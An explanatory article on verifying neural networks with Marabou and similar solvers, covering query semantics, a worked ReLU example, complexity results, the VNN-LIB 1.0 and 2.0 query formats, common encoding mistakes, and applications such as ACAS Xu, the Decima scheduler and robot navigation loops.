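# Marabou and other solvers for verifying neural networks

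## What a neural network verifier is asked and what it answers

Marabou is a free, open-source program for verifying neural networks. A user gives it a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Marabou then either finds an input in that range whose output meets the condition, or proves that there is none. The condition normally describes something the user does not want to happen, so a proof means that it cannot happen for any input in the range. Several other programs do this using different methods.

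These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a number b to max(0, b). A ReLU's phase is active when it passes its input through unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Fixing the phase of every ReLU leaves only weighted sums and constants, so the network becomes a linear function plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and the switching between pieces makes it hard to reason about.

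### What testing leaves open

This line of tools began with work on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype in which 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2GB. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a faulty region can lie between any two tested points.

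Adversarial attacks are algorithms that deliberately search for a bad input, usually by following the network's gradients. They find far more failures than random sampling does, but a failed attack does not prove that no bad input exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, count both testing and attacks among the methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks to contain violations at chosen points, ran strong attacks against them, and kept only the violations that every attack missed. Of the 26 networks, 22 had at least seven such hidden violations, most of them very close to the decision boundary. This shows that a network can withstand strong attacks and still contain violations, though it doesn't measure how often ordinary networks do, because these violations were planted.

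A verifier analyzes the network's equations instead of running the network on samples, so its result covers every input in the stated range. A proof applies only to the input range and output condition given in the query, so anyone judging a verification claim should look at the query first.

### The query and its verdicts

A verification query has three parts: a network N, a condition φ on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the notation of a tutorial by one of Marabou's developers, Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, ψ is the property that the outputs ought to have, and the verifier must decide whether

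there exists an x such that φ(x) holds and ψ(N(x)) fails.

If such an x exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and x is a counterexample to the property. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds. Newcomers often reverse these meanings because SAT sounds like success. The annual competition for these tools uses the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) treats each specification as the definition of a counterexample.

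A SAT verdict means that the network can violate the property as written, but the property itself may be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and found that it could on 35 networks. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

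A verifier can also end without a verdict in two ways. A timeout means that it ran out of its allotted time, and "unknown" means that it finished without reaching either conclusion. Neither is even weak evidence that the property holds. On another ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues obtained UNSAT for 41 networks and a timeout for the remaining 4, which left it undetermined whether the property held for those 4.

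### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and let

b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2,

f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2),

y = f1 + f2.

Suppose the output y is supposed to stay below 2.5. The query then asks for an allowed input with y ≥ 2.5. There are two ReLUs, hence four combinations of phases, and in each of them y has a simple formula:

| f1 | f2 | y equals | Largest value of y |
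|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, and the query is UNSAT.

Each row of the table is a linear program (LP), a system of linear equations and inequalities, sometimes with a linear quantity to maximise. The first row, with the query's condition added, demands 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 and x1 ≤ 1 together, which is impossible, and the other rows fail in the same manner. Computers solve linear programs efficiently even with very many variables. What a linear program cannot express is the "either active or inactive" of a ReLU:

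(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) deals with formulas that combine arithmetic statements using "and", "or" and "not". An SMT solver has a logical engine that chooses among the cases and a second component that checks whether the arithmetic in the chosen case has a solution. Marabou grew out of work on SMT.

Interval arithmetic bounds y with much less computation by pushing ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], b1 and b2 both lie in [−2, 2]. Then f1 and f2 lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to settle the query, whose threshold is 2.5. It is loose because f1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and f2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima even though no single input produces both. If the threshold were 4.5, this bound would be enough to settle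 the query.

If the threshold is 1.5 instead, the query is SAT, because at the input (1, 0) both b1 and b2 equal 1, so y = 2. Checking this takes one run of the network. Random testing easily finds a violating input at this threshold, but finding one gets harder as the threshold rises towards 2. At 1.999, about one input in 4,000 violates the property, and a thousand random tests would miss all of them nearly 78% of the time. At exactly 2, the query is still SAT, but the violating inputs form the edge x1 = 1 of the square, which random sampling hits with probability zero.

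### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query of the kind it supports. Interval arithmetic by itself is sound but incomplete. Its bounds always contain the true range of y, but they can't settle the query at a threshold of 2.5, so the result has to be "unknown". Checking all four phase combinations is both sound and complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a complete method's search can take exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete method uses a polynomial-time approximation.

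Completeness holds only for supported queries. Marabou's core procedure is complete for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, which excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Soundness is usually proved for an algorithm that uses exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound but implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they said that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

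### Local robustness

The property that people verify most often is local robustness: small changes to a given input should not change the network's classification of it. For an input x and a radius δ, Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, the network assigns x′ the same label as x.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box around x. For an image this means that every pixel may shift by up to δ, all of them at once. If c is the label of x and the highest score wins, the corresponding query asks for an x′ in the box and some other label j with

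N_j(x′) ≥ N_c(x′).

"Some other label" is an "or" over all the rival classes. A user can encode it in one query or run a separate query for each rival. If the queries are separate, all of them must return UNSAT for the property to hold.

Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness at five arbitrarily chosen points. At the first point, the network was not robust for a radius of δ = 0.05, and the solver found a counterexample in 24 seconds. It was robust for δ = 0.025, and the proof took 609 seconds. At the fifth point, the network was robust at every radius they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1, because larger boxes let more ReLUs change phase.

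Such a result covers one box around one point. Katz and colleagues also formulated a global version, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small region. They could prove the global version only for small networks.

### Why the problem is hard, and how much that matters

Deciding a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that if the query is SAT, a computer can quickly check a short piece of evidence for that answer, and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into a ReLU query. A fast method for all ReLU queries would therefore solve all those problems quickly too. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

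Katz and colleagues argued for the second part by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

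1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output neuron adds up the n clauses, and the query asks for an output of n. An input that meets the query is a solution of the formula.

But a network's inputs are continuous, so the construction must also exclude values like one half. Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. This fails because the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, which the requirement allows. Requiring the value to equal ε does work, since only 0 and 1 satisfy that within [0, 1]. The theorem still holds, because Sälzer and Lange repaired this half of the proof and a gap they found in the other half. There, the original argument used the violating input itself as the short evidence, without showing that it can always be written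 in few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phases of the ReLUs. Once these are fixed, a linear program can check in polynomial time whether a violating input exists.

Restricting the shape of the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm showed in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that it remains NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four neurons. Limiting the number of inputs does not remove the difficulty either. Enumerating the linear pieces of a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons takes on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that no algorithm does essentially better on every instance, assuming that 3-SAT needs exponential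 time.

All of these results concern the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, again under a standard assumption, that the problem remains hard in the worst case even when a little random noise is added to the weights. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the experience with ACAS Xu suggests that many queries about them are manageable. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of phases. Yet Katz and colleagues report no search deeper than 69 nested guesses, and they often found that after they had guessed the phases of about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the rest.

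A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The number of ReLUs that can still switch phase within the query's input range is probably a better one. This fits Sälzer and Lange's proof that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit. Because the general problem is NP-complete, no tool can be sound, complete and fast on every query unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Users can therefore expect some timeouts even on fairly small networks. A SAT verdict comes with an input that anyone can check by running the network on it, but an UNSAT verdict has no comparably short evidence in general unless NP = coNP, which is also widely believed to be false.

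### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Marabou succeeded Reluplex, the solver behind the ACAS Xu results. Reluplex (2017) extended the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs directly. *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presented Marabou, a rewrite from scratch with its own linear programming engine, support for other piecewise-linear activation functions, some reasoning about the network as a whole, and parallel execution. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) described the current generation, which uses a newer search procedure, DeepSoI, by default instead of the Reluplex procedure. It handles more than ten types of non-linear constraint and can produce a checkable proof certificate for an UNSAT verdict. The alternatives to Marabou are general-purpose SMT and mixed integer programming solvers, tools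 such as α,β-CROWN that combine fast layer-by-layer bounds with branching, and tools such as NNV and CORA that compute the set of outputs a network can reach.

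## Writing a query: model files, VNN-LIB and Marabou's Python interface

A solver needs the trained network in a file it can read, together with conditions on the inputs and outputs. In the small example network, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the output y should stay below 2.5. To turn this requirement into a query, the user exports the network, bounds the inputs, negates the requirement and writes the result in a language the solver accepts.

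### Exporting the network

Most verifiers read ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores a network as a graph of operations together with its weights. The example network takes three operations: a matrix multiplication that produces b1 and b2, a ReLU, and a second multiplication that adds f1 and f2. Training frameworks such as PyTorch can write ONNX files.

The export can change the network, for instance by dropping a preprocessing step or reordering the inputs. The simplest check is to run the file in ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX networks, and compare its outputs with the original network's. The test inputs must be ones where a mistake would change the output. The example network outputs 2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so either point would reveal swapped inputs, but (0, 0) would not.

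The solver then translates the ONNX file into its own representation, and this step can also introduce errors. Marabou's *ONNX Example*, a script in the tool's documentation, evaluates a network with both Marabou and ONNX Runtime and requires the outputs to agree to within 10⁻⁶. This checks whether Marabou reads the file correctly, but not whether the file matches the trained network. For this step, NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* has users state the order of the input's dimensions, such as batch, channels and two spatial dimensions for an image. If the order is wrong, the network could receive a scrambled image.

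### Bounding the inputs and negating the requirement

The example's input box goes into the query unchanged. We replace the requirement "y < 2.5" with its negation, "y ≥ 2.5", so that any solution to the query violates the requirement.

Whether an inequality is strict can change the verdict. Suppose the requirement were y ≤ 2, which holds everywhere. Its negation is y > 2, and that query is UNSAT. But the linear constraints in Marabou's Python documentation are all equations, bounds or "less than or equal to" inequalities, so a user might write y ≥ 2 instead. That query is SAT because y is exactly 2 at (1, 0), and the solver would report a violation of a requirement that holds. One way around this is to ask for y ≥ 2.001. An UNSAT verdict proves the slightly weaker statement that y stays below 2.001.

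### The query in VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB is the common language for writing such conditions. Version 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. In the style of the competition's files, the example query reads:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
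```

Each operator comes before its arguments. Names that begin with X are inputs and names that begin with Y are outputs. Numbering starts at zero, so x1 is X_0. A solution has to satisfy all the assertions. The network is in a separate file. Isac gives the command for running Marabou on both files, which for this example would be `./Marabou example.onnx example.vnnlib`.

Real queries are much longer. A local robustness query for a 28 × 28 pixel image needs 1,568 bounds for the input box alone. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes solver queries as very difficult to read or write, and tools such as Vehicle and CAISAR generate them from a more readable specification.

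### The query in Python

Marabou's Python interface, Maraboupy, takes the same bounds as function calls:

```python
import numpy as np
from maraboupy import Marabou

network = Marabou.read_onnx("example.onnx")
x = np.array(network.inputVars).flatten()
y = np.array(network.outputVars).flatten()[0]

for v in x:
    network.setLowerBound(v, -1.0)
    network.setUpperBound(v, 1.0)
network.setLowerBound(y, 2.5)

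result = network.solve()
```

Marabou gives every input, neuron and output a variable number. `inputVars` and `outputVars` hold the numbers for the network's inputs and outputs in arrays of the same shape, and the calls to `flatten` turn these arrays into plain lists.

According to Marabou's documentation of this class, `solve` returns a dictionary of satisfying values and an object with statistics. The dictionary is empty if the query is UNSAT. Isac calls the online documentation outdated, so users should check what their installed release returns. A run that times out also has no satisfying values to return, so a script shouldn't treat every empty dictionary as proof of UNSAT.

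For conditions on several variables at once, the documentation offers `addInequality`, which takes a list of variables, a list of coefficients and a constant, and requires the weighted sum to be at most the constant. A "greater than" condition therefore needs its signs reversed. The condition y ≥ x1 + 1.5, for example, becomes x1 − y ≤ −1.5:

```python
network.addInequality([x[0], y], [1.0, -1.0], -1.5)
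```

This query is also UNSAT. In the example network, y − x1 equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it never exceeds 1.

### The four faults of version 1.0

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that VNN-LIB 1.0 can express too little and has no formal syntax, numeric types or defined semantics.

Because there was no official grammar, each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers came to accept different variants of the language. The Python package *vnnlib* is meant to accept everything accepted by an example parser written for the competition, so that script was serving as the reference. Published examples also differ in syntax. The file above declares its variables and uses the name X_0, while a 1.0 query printed by Roy and colleagues has no declarations and uses X0. Researchers also disagree about what the language contains. Roy and colleagues say that versions 1.0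 and 2.0 have the same arithmetic operations, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that 1.0 could not express.

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, so comparing two networks requires merging them into a single ONNX file first. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then can't share bounds between copies of the same network, and that the verified file is no longer the one deployed.

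Two competition benchmarks had to work around these limits. LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its authors had approximated the controller by a set of linear models and wanted to check that the approximation error stays within given limits:

A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U.

Here f is the network, A·x + b is one of the linear models, and L and U are the limits on the error. The condition involves both the input x and the output f(x), which the paper could not express in VNN-LIB. It therefore adds a skip connection, which carries the input values past the other layers to the output, and then a linear layer that combines the two. In the small example, the same method would add an output z = y − x1 and the constraint z ≥ 1.5. The drawback is that solvers verify a modified network and have to support skip connections.

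The second benchmark, ml4acopf, uses networks that predict how to run an electrical grid. The predictions have to satisfy physical constraints, such as power balance at every node, and these involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark adds layers to the network that compute how badly a prediction violates the constraints. The original network uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, but the combined one also contains sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions. Some tools that could have handled the original may therefore be unable to handle the combined network. Bright and nnenum, two verifiers for ReLU networks, entered the 2026 competition but did not take part in this benchmark.

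Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but many solvers treat them as functions on the real numbers. Because version 1.0 has no numeric types, a user can't state whether the verdict should be about the floating-point network or the real-valued function. Version 1.0 also has no semantics, so no document defines exactly which mathematical problem a given file poses. Roy and colleagues argue that without such a definition, nobody can prove the correctness of a solver or of a tool that generates or simplifies queries. They add that the lack of a definition holds back the development of proof certificates.

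### What version 2.0 changes

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A 2.0 query starts with a `vnnlib-version` line and then declares the network before constraining it. After the version line, the example reads:

```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
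(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))

(assert (>= Y[0,0] 2.5))
```

The shape [1,2] means one sample with two values. Every dimension needs an index, so X[0] would be an error. The type `real` explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers. For a verdict about the floating-point network, the user writes a type such as `float32` instead. A query may not mix `real` with other types, and VNN-LIB 2.0 does not automatically convert between floating-point types.

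The names in the query do not have to match those in the ONNX file. The user says which file belongs to which declared network when calling the solver, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by their order. Roy and colleagues chose this so that a query still works after someone re-exports the model. But if a re-export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the query remains valid and constrains the wrong ones.

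A condition can refer to inputs and outputs together, so LinearizeNN's skip connection is no longer necessary. The condition from the Python example becomes:

```
(assert (>= Y[0,0] (+ X[0,0] 1.5)))
```

The grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine. The quadratic terms in ml4acopf could therefore be moved into the query, but the trigonometric ones would have to stay in the network.

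A 2.0 query can also declare several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and hidden values inside a network. To check whether y can ever fall when x1 rises, for instance, a user compares two runs of the example network:

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input V real [1,2])
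  (declare-output W real [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] V[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] W[0,0]))
```

With the same box for both inputs, this query is UNSAT, because b1 and b2 both grow with x1. The keyword `equal-to` means that both declarations use the same model file. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both keywords let the solver reuse what it has deduced about one network when it analyses the other. To constrain a hidden value, the user declares it with `declare-hidden` and gives its name in the ONNX file, so such a query does depend on the file's internal names.

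### The network theory

A VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate file, so its meaning depends on that file's meaning. ONNX keeps changing and has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define formal semantics for a subset of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Roy and colleagues deal with this through what they call a network theory, a list of everything VNN-LIB needs from a model format: its number types, its tensors (arrays of numbers), a way to name values inside a network, rules for checking that a model has the declared inputs and outputs, and a function that maps each model to the mathematical function it computes. They define the syntax, types and semantics of VNN-LIB using only this list. Each version of ONNX supplies its own entries for the list, so if a new version adds a number type, only that version's entries change, not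 VNN-LIB.

The same method works for `real`. Roy and colleagues take an existing network theory, replace its number types with the real numbers and interpret the models accordingly. The rest of the language still applies. They also formalised the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure its parts are consistent with each other.

A network theory separates VNN-LIB from ONNX but doesn't supply the semantics that ONNX lacks. Until someone writes those semantics down, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query has an exact meaning only under an assumed interpretation of the model file. The query also doesn't state the ONNX version, which the solver reads from the model file, so a verification claim should record the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes omit this information.

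### How far solvers have adopted version 2.0

The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0, and all 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both 1.0 and 2.0 versions. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and used the 1.0 version when a file contained something they couldn't process. Success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a tool supports the new features, since version 1.0 could express the same queries.

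Four other benchmarks, with 50 queries each, were available only in version 2.0. Six of the 13 tools scored on at least one of them: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, its Python successor n2v, and CORA. On the benchmark with isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, 46 of them as UNSAT, and three other tools solved between 32 and 40. The monotonicity benchmark looks easier, since four tools solved all 50 queries and a fifth solved 47. However, every answer was SAT, so no tool had to prove anything about two linked networks. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored on the benchmark for a network with several kinds of input, where every answer was also SAT.

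Marabou did not enter, so these results don't show whether it supports 2.0. A 1.0 file or the Python interface is safer for Marabou unless the documentation for the installed release lists 2.0 support.

The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year. To make the switch easier, Daggitt and his collaborators published parsers for C++, Python and Julia. The standard also defines a `supports` command that solvers use to report which features they support. The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports, and users can search it for solvers that support particular features, such as polynomial arithmetic and convolutions.

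### Mistakes that change the question

A solver can correctly answer a query that isn't the one the user meant to ask. The most basic mistake is to write the requirement itself instead of its negation. If the user writes y ≤ 2.5, for example, the solver returns SAT with an input such as (0, 0), where y is 0. The mistake is easy to notice here because the supposed counterexample meets the requirement. It is harder to notice when the requirement always fails. If the requirement is y ≤ −1 and the user writes that as the query, the solver returns UNSAT because y is never negative. This looks like a proof, although every input violates the requirement. Running the network on a single allowed input would expose the mistake.

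Reversing an inequality has similar effects. Most classifiers choose the class with the highest score, but the ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so a query written with the usual inequality checks for the opposite condition.

Robustness queries need an "or" over the rival classes, and it is easy to write an "and" by mistake. A user who writes a separate assertion for each rival asks for an input where all of them score at least as high as the correct class at once. If the correct class scores 1 and its two rivals score 2 and 0, the network has misclassified the input, yet this input does not satisfy both assertions. The query can then be UNSAT for a network that is not robust. The rivals belong inside one assertion:

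```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Marabou's Python interface does this with `addDisjunctionConstraint`. A user can test an existing combined query by running a separate query for each rival. If any of them returns SAT when the combined query returned UNSAT, the combined query is wrong.

Wrong normalisation is harder to spot. Many networks expect rescaled inputs, and the bounds in the query have to use the same scale. Suppose the example network's inputs are sensor readings from 0 to 100, and the system rescales each reading r to (r − 50)/50. A user who enters the bounds 0 and 100 lets x1 go up to 100, which corresponds to a reading of 5,050. The solver then finds violations at inputs that no sensor could produce, which is obvious once the user converts those inputs back to the original units.

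If the sensors read from 0 to 0.1 instead, the mistake produces a false proof. The correct rescaling is 20r − 1, but the unconverted bounds confine x1 and x2 to a small part of the true range, where y never exceeds 0.2. The solver would return UNSAT for y ≥ 1.5, although the property fails on the full range. An UNSAT result gives the user no counterexample to inspect, so the user has to check that rescaled samples of real data fall within the query's input bounds.

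Marabou's `read_nnet` function, which loads networks in the .nnet format, has an option that builds the normalisation into the first and last layers. The option is off by default, and unless the user turns it on, input bounds and output thresholds given in physical units are wrong.

Contradictory input constraints make every property appear to hold. If someone swaps the two limits and writes x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1, no input is allowed, and the solver returns UNSAT for any output condition. A less obvious contradiction is adding x1 + x2 ≥ 3 to the original box, where the sum is never more than 2. A simple test is to delete the output condition and run the query again. The result should be SAT, since any allowed input now solves the query. The type checker of version 2.0 does not catch this mistake, because the query is well formed and UNSAT is the correct answer.

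## What Marabou has been used to verify

Researchers have applied Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex to networks that steer aircraft and robots, and they have used Marabou to explain predictions. Some of this work needs only bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Other work involves several copies of a network, its hidden neurons or a second network, and most of the effort there goes into encoding the problem. Marabou's developers often list a job scheduler and a wildfire detector among its uses, but the published results for both came at least partly from other solvers.

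### ACAS Xu

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The designers trained a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

The properties can be written as ordinary queries. One of them requires that "clear of conflict" is never the chosen advisory when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The input condition is a set of bounds on distance, angles and speeds. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so a violation is an input within these bounds for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. Four linear inequalities express this output condition. Using Reluplex, Katz and colleagues obtained UNSAT on all 42 networks they tested for this property. Marabou has since been run on the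 same networks, and Wu and colleagues report proof certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks.

Each of these proofs concerns a single advisory from a single network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, switches between the 45 networks, sensor errors and how the aircraft respond, none of which are included in the queries.

### The Decima job scheduler

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether Decima, a job scheduler for computing clusters, is strategy-proof, meaning that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating its size. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which have to wait for others. A graph neural network, which passes information along the graph's edges, scores every stage that is ready to run, and Decima picks the stage with the highest score to run next.

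They start from a concrete set of jobs and pick one that Decima does not schedule next. For each of its ready stages, let d be the true total duration and n the true number of tasks. The owner may report any d′ and n′ such that

d ≤ d′ ≤ 20d, n ≤ n′ ≤ 20n and d′/n′ ≥ d/n.

The last condition stops the owner from understating the average length of a task. Multiplying out the fractions gives n·d′ ≥ d·n′, which is linear because d and n are constants. The property fails if some ready stage of this job then scores higher than every ready stage of the other jobs.

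For a fixed set of job graphs, the message passing unrolls into a feed-forward network with skip connections. It has 140 layers and a median of 5,845 activations for five jobs, or 10,997 for ten. The activations are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

Of 298 queries, the study reports 257 proved, 20 disproved and 28 unknown. These results add up to 305, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong. A separate table of running times lists 275 queries solved within the one-hour limit. By either count, Decima is strategy-proof in most of the tested situations but not all. The researchers chose situations in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, so the share of violations doesn't estimate how often users could cheat in practice.

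A false report might also bring an advantage only after several decisions. The researchers therefore enumerated the possible sequences of five decisions and allowed exaggeration by a factor of up to ten. They report verdicts for 30 starting situations. An exact encoding proved the property in 22 of them and found violations in the other 8. An encoding that took less computation but ignored the earlier decisions proved the property in only 19. It couldn't confirm any violation, because it also allowed sequences that Decima would never produce.

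The figures above are weak evidence about Marabou's own search procedure, and it is unclear how much Marabou contributed to them. The 2022 study calls its tool vegas and used Gurobi, a commercial integer programming solver, for queries that bounds alone did not settle. It also lists Marabou among the existing tools that would have needed considerable extra programming to handle such networks. Wu and colleagues, in *Marabou 2.0*, nevertheless present Decima as an application of Marabou. They explain that graph neural networks are hard to represent directly in ONNX, and that the Python interface made it possible to enter the network as individual constraints. The difficulty was therefore in writing the model file, since VNN-LIB can express the property.

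The proofs also assume fixed job graphs. They don't cover a user who divides a job into different stages, or a workload that the researchers did not test. Proofs covering every workload with the same graphs would need a second copy of the network, and the researchers left them for future work.

### Loops in a robot's navigation policy

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022) uses Marabou to look for situations in which a small wheeled robot turns on the spot forever. The robot has no map. Its network, which has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs, receives seven distance readings from laser sensors and the angle and distance to the target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The researchers trained such networks with three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 780 of them, all with a success rate of at least 96% during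 training.

Finding a loop requires reasoning about several decisions, and each one changes the next input. The researchers simplified this by spacing the sensors 30° apart, which is also the angle of one turn. If the readings are ℓ1 to ℓ7, a right turn shifts them by one position, so that the next readings are ℓ2 to ℓ8 and only ℓ8 is new. A left turn then restores the original readings. The query for a two-step loop therefore contains two copies of the network N and asks for readings such that

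N(ℓ1, …, ℓ7, a, d) = right and N(ℓ2, …, ℓ8, a′, d) = left,

where d is the distance to the target, a is the angle to it, and a′ is that angle after the turn. Any solution is an infinite loop, because the network is deterministic and the robot is back where it started. Every reading must be at least 20 cm, so that the robot has room to move.

A full circle takes twelve turns, so a query about endless turning in one direction contains twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total, compared with 64 for the two-step loop. The two-step queries usually took minutes and the twelve-step queries hours, with a limit of 12 hours. The table combines the left and right circles, for a total of 520 circle queries per algorithm.

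| Training algorithm | Two-step loop: SAT | Two-step loop: UNSAT | Full circle: SAT | Full circle: UNSAT | Full circle: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 0 | 112 | 138 | 270 |
| Reinforce | 145 | 115 | 125 | 282 | 113 |
| PPO | 214 | 45 | 56 | 396 | 68 |

Marabou found two-step loops in 619 of the 780 networks, all of which had looked successful in training. The researchers also reproduced some of the faulty behaviour on the physical robot. Across the loop queries and three properties about collisions, only two networks had no known violation.

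The UNSAT results don't rule out all loops. The queries counted a turn only if its score beat every other action's score by a set margin. For one-step queries, this margin was larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores that the researchers had observed in normal operation. For loops, they divided the margin by the number of steps. A network with an UNSAT result could still loop if its turns' scores led by less than the margin. The queries also covered only loops on the spot, so a robot that passes them might still drive in circles around an obstacle and never reach its target.

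Wu and colleagues write that Marabou finds loops where gradient-based methods find none. Amir and colleagues compared the two approaches only on collisions, where the gradient attack found 1,421 violations and Marabou found 2,126. They considered such attacks unsuitable for multi-step properties and did not run them on loops.

This case needs equations relating the inputs of the two network copies, which a user can add in Marabou's Python interface or in VNN-LIB 2.0. With VNN-LIB 1.0, the user must merge the copies into one ONNX file. That is possible here because the query fixes the sequence of turns in advance, so the inputs of both copies depend linearly on ten numbers (eight readings, the angle and the distance).

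### Provably sufficient explanations

A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of input features whose values guarantee that prediction, however the other features vary within a chosen range. *VeriX* (2022) and related work compute such explanations by calling a verifier repeatedly.

The basic procedure goes through the features one at a time. It lets each feature vary, along with any it has already freed, and uses the solver to search for an input that changes the prediction. If no such input exists (UNSAT), the feature stays free. If the solver finds one (SAT), the procedure fixes the feature at its original value again and adds it to the explanation.

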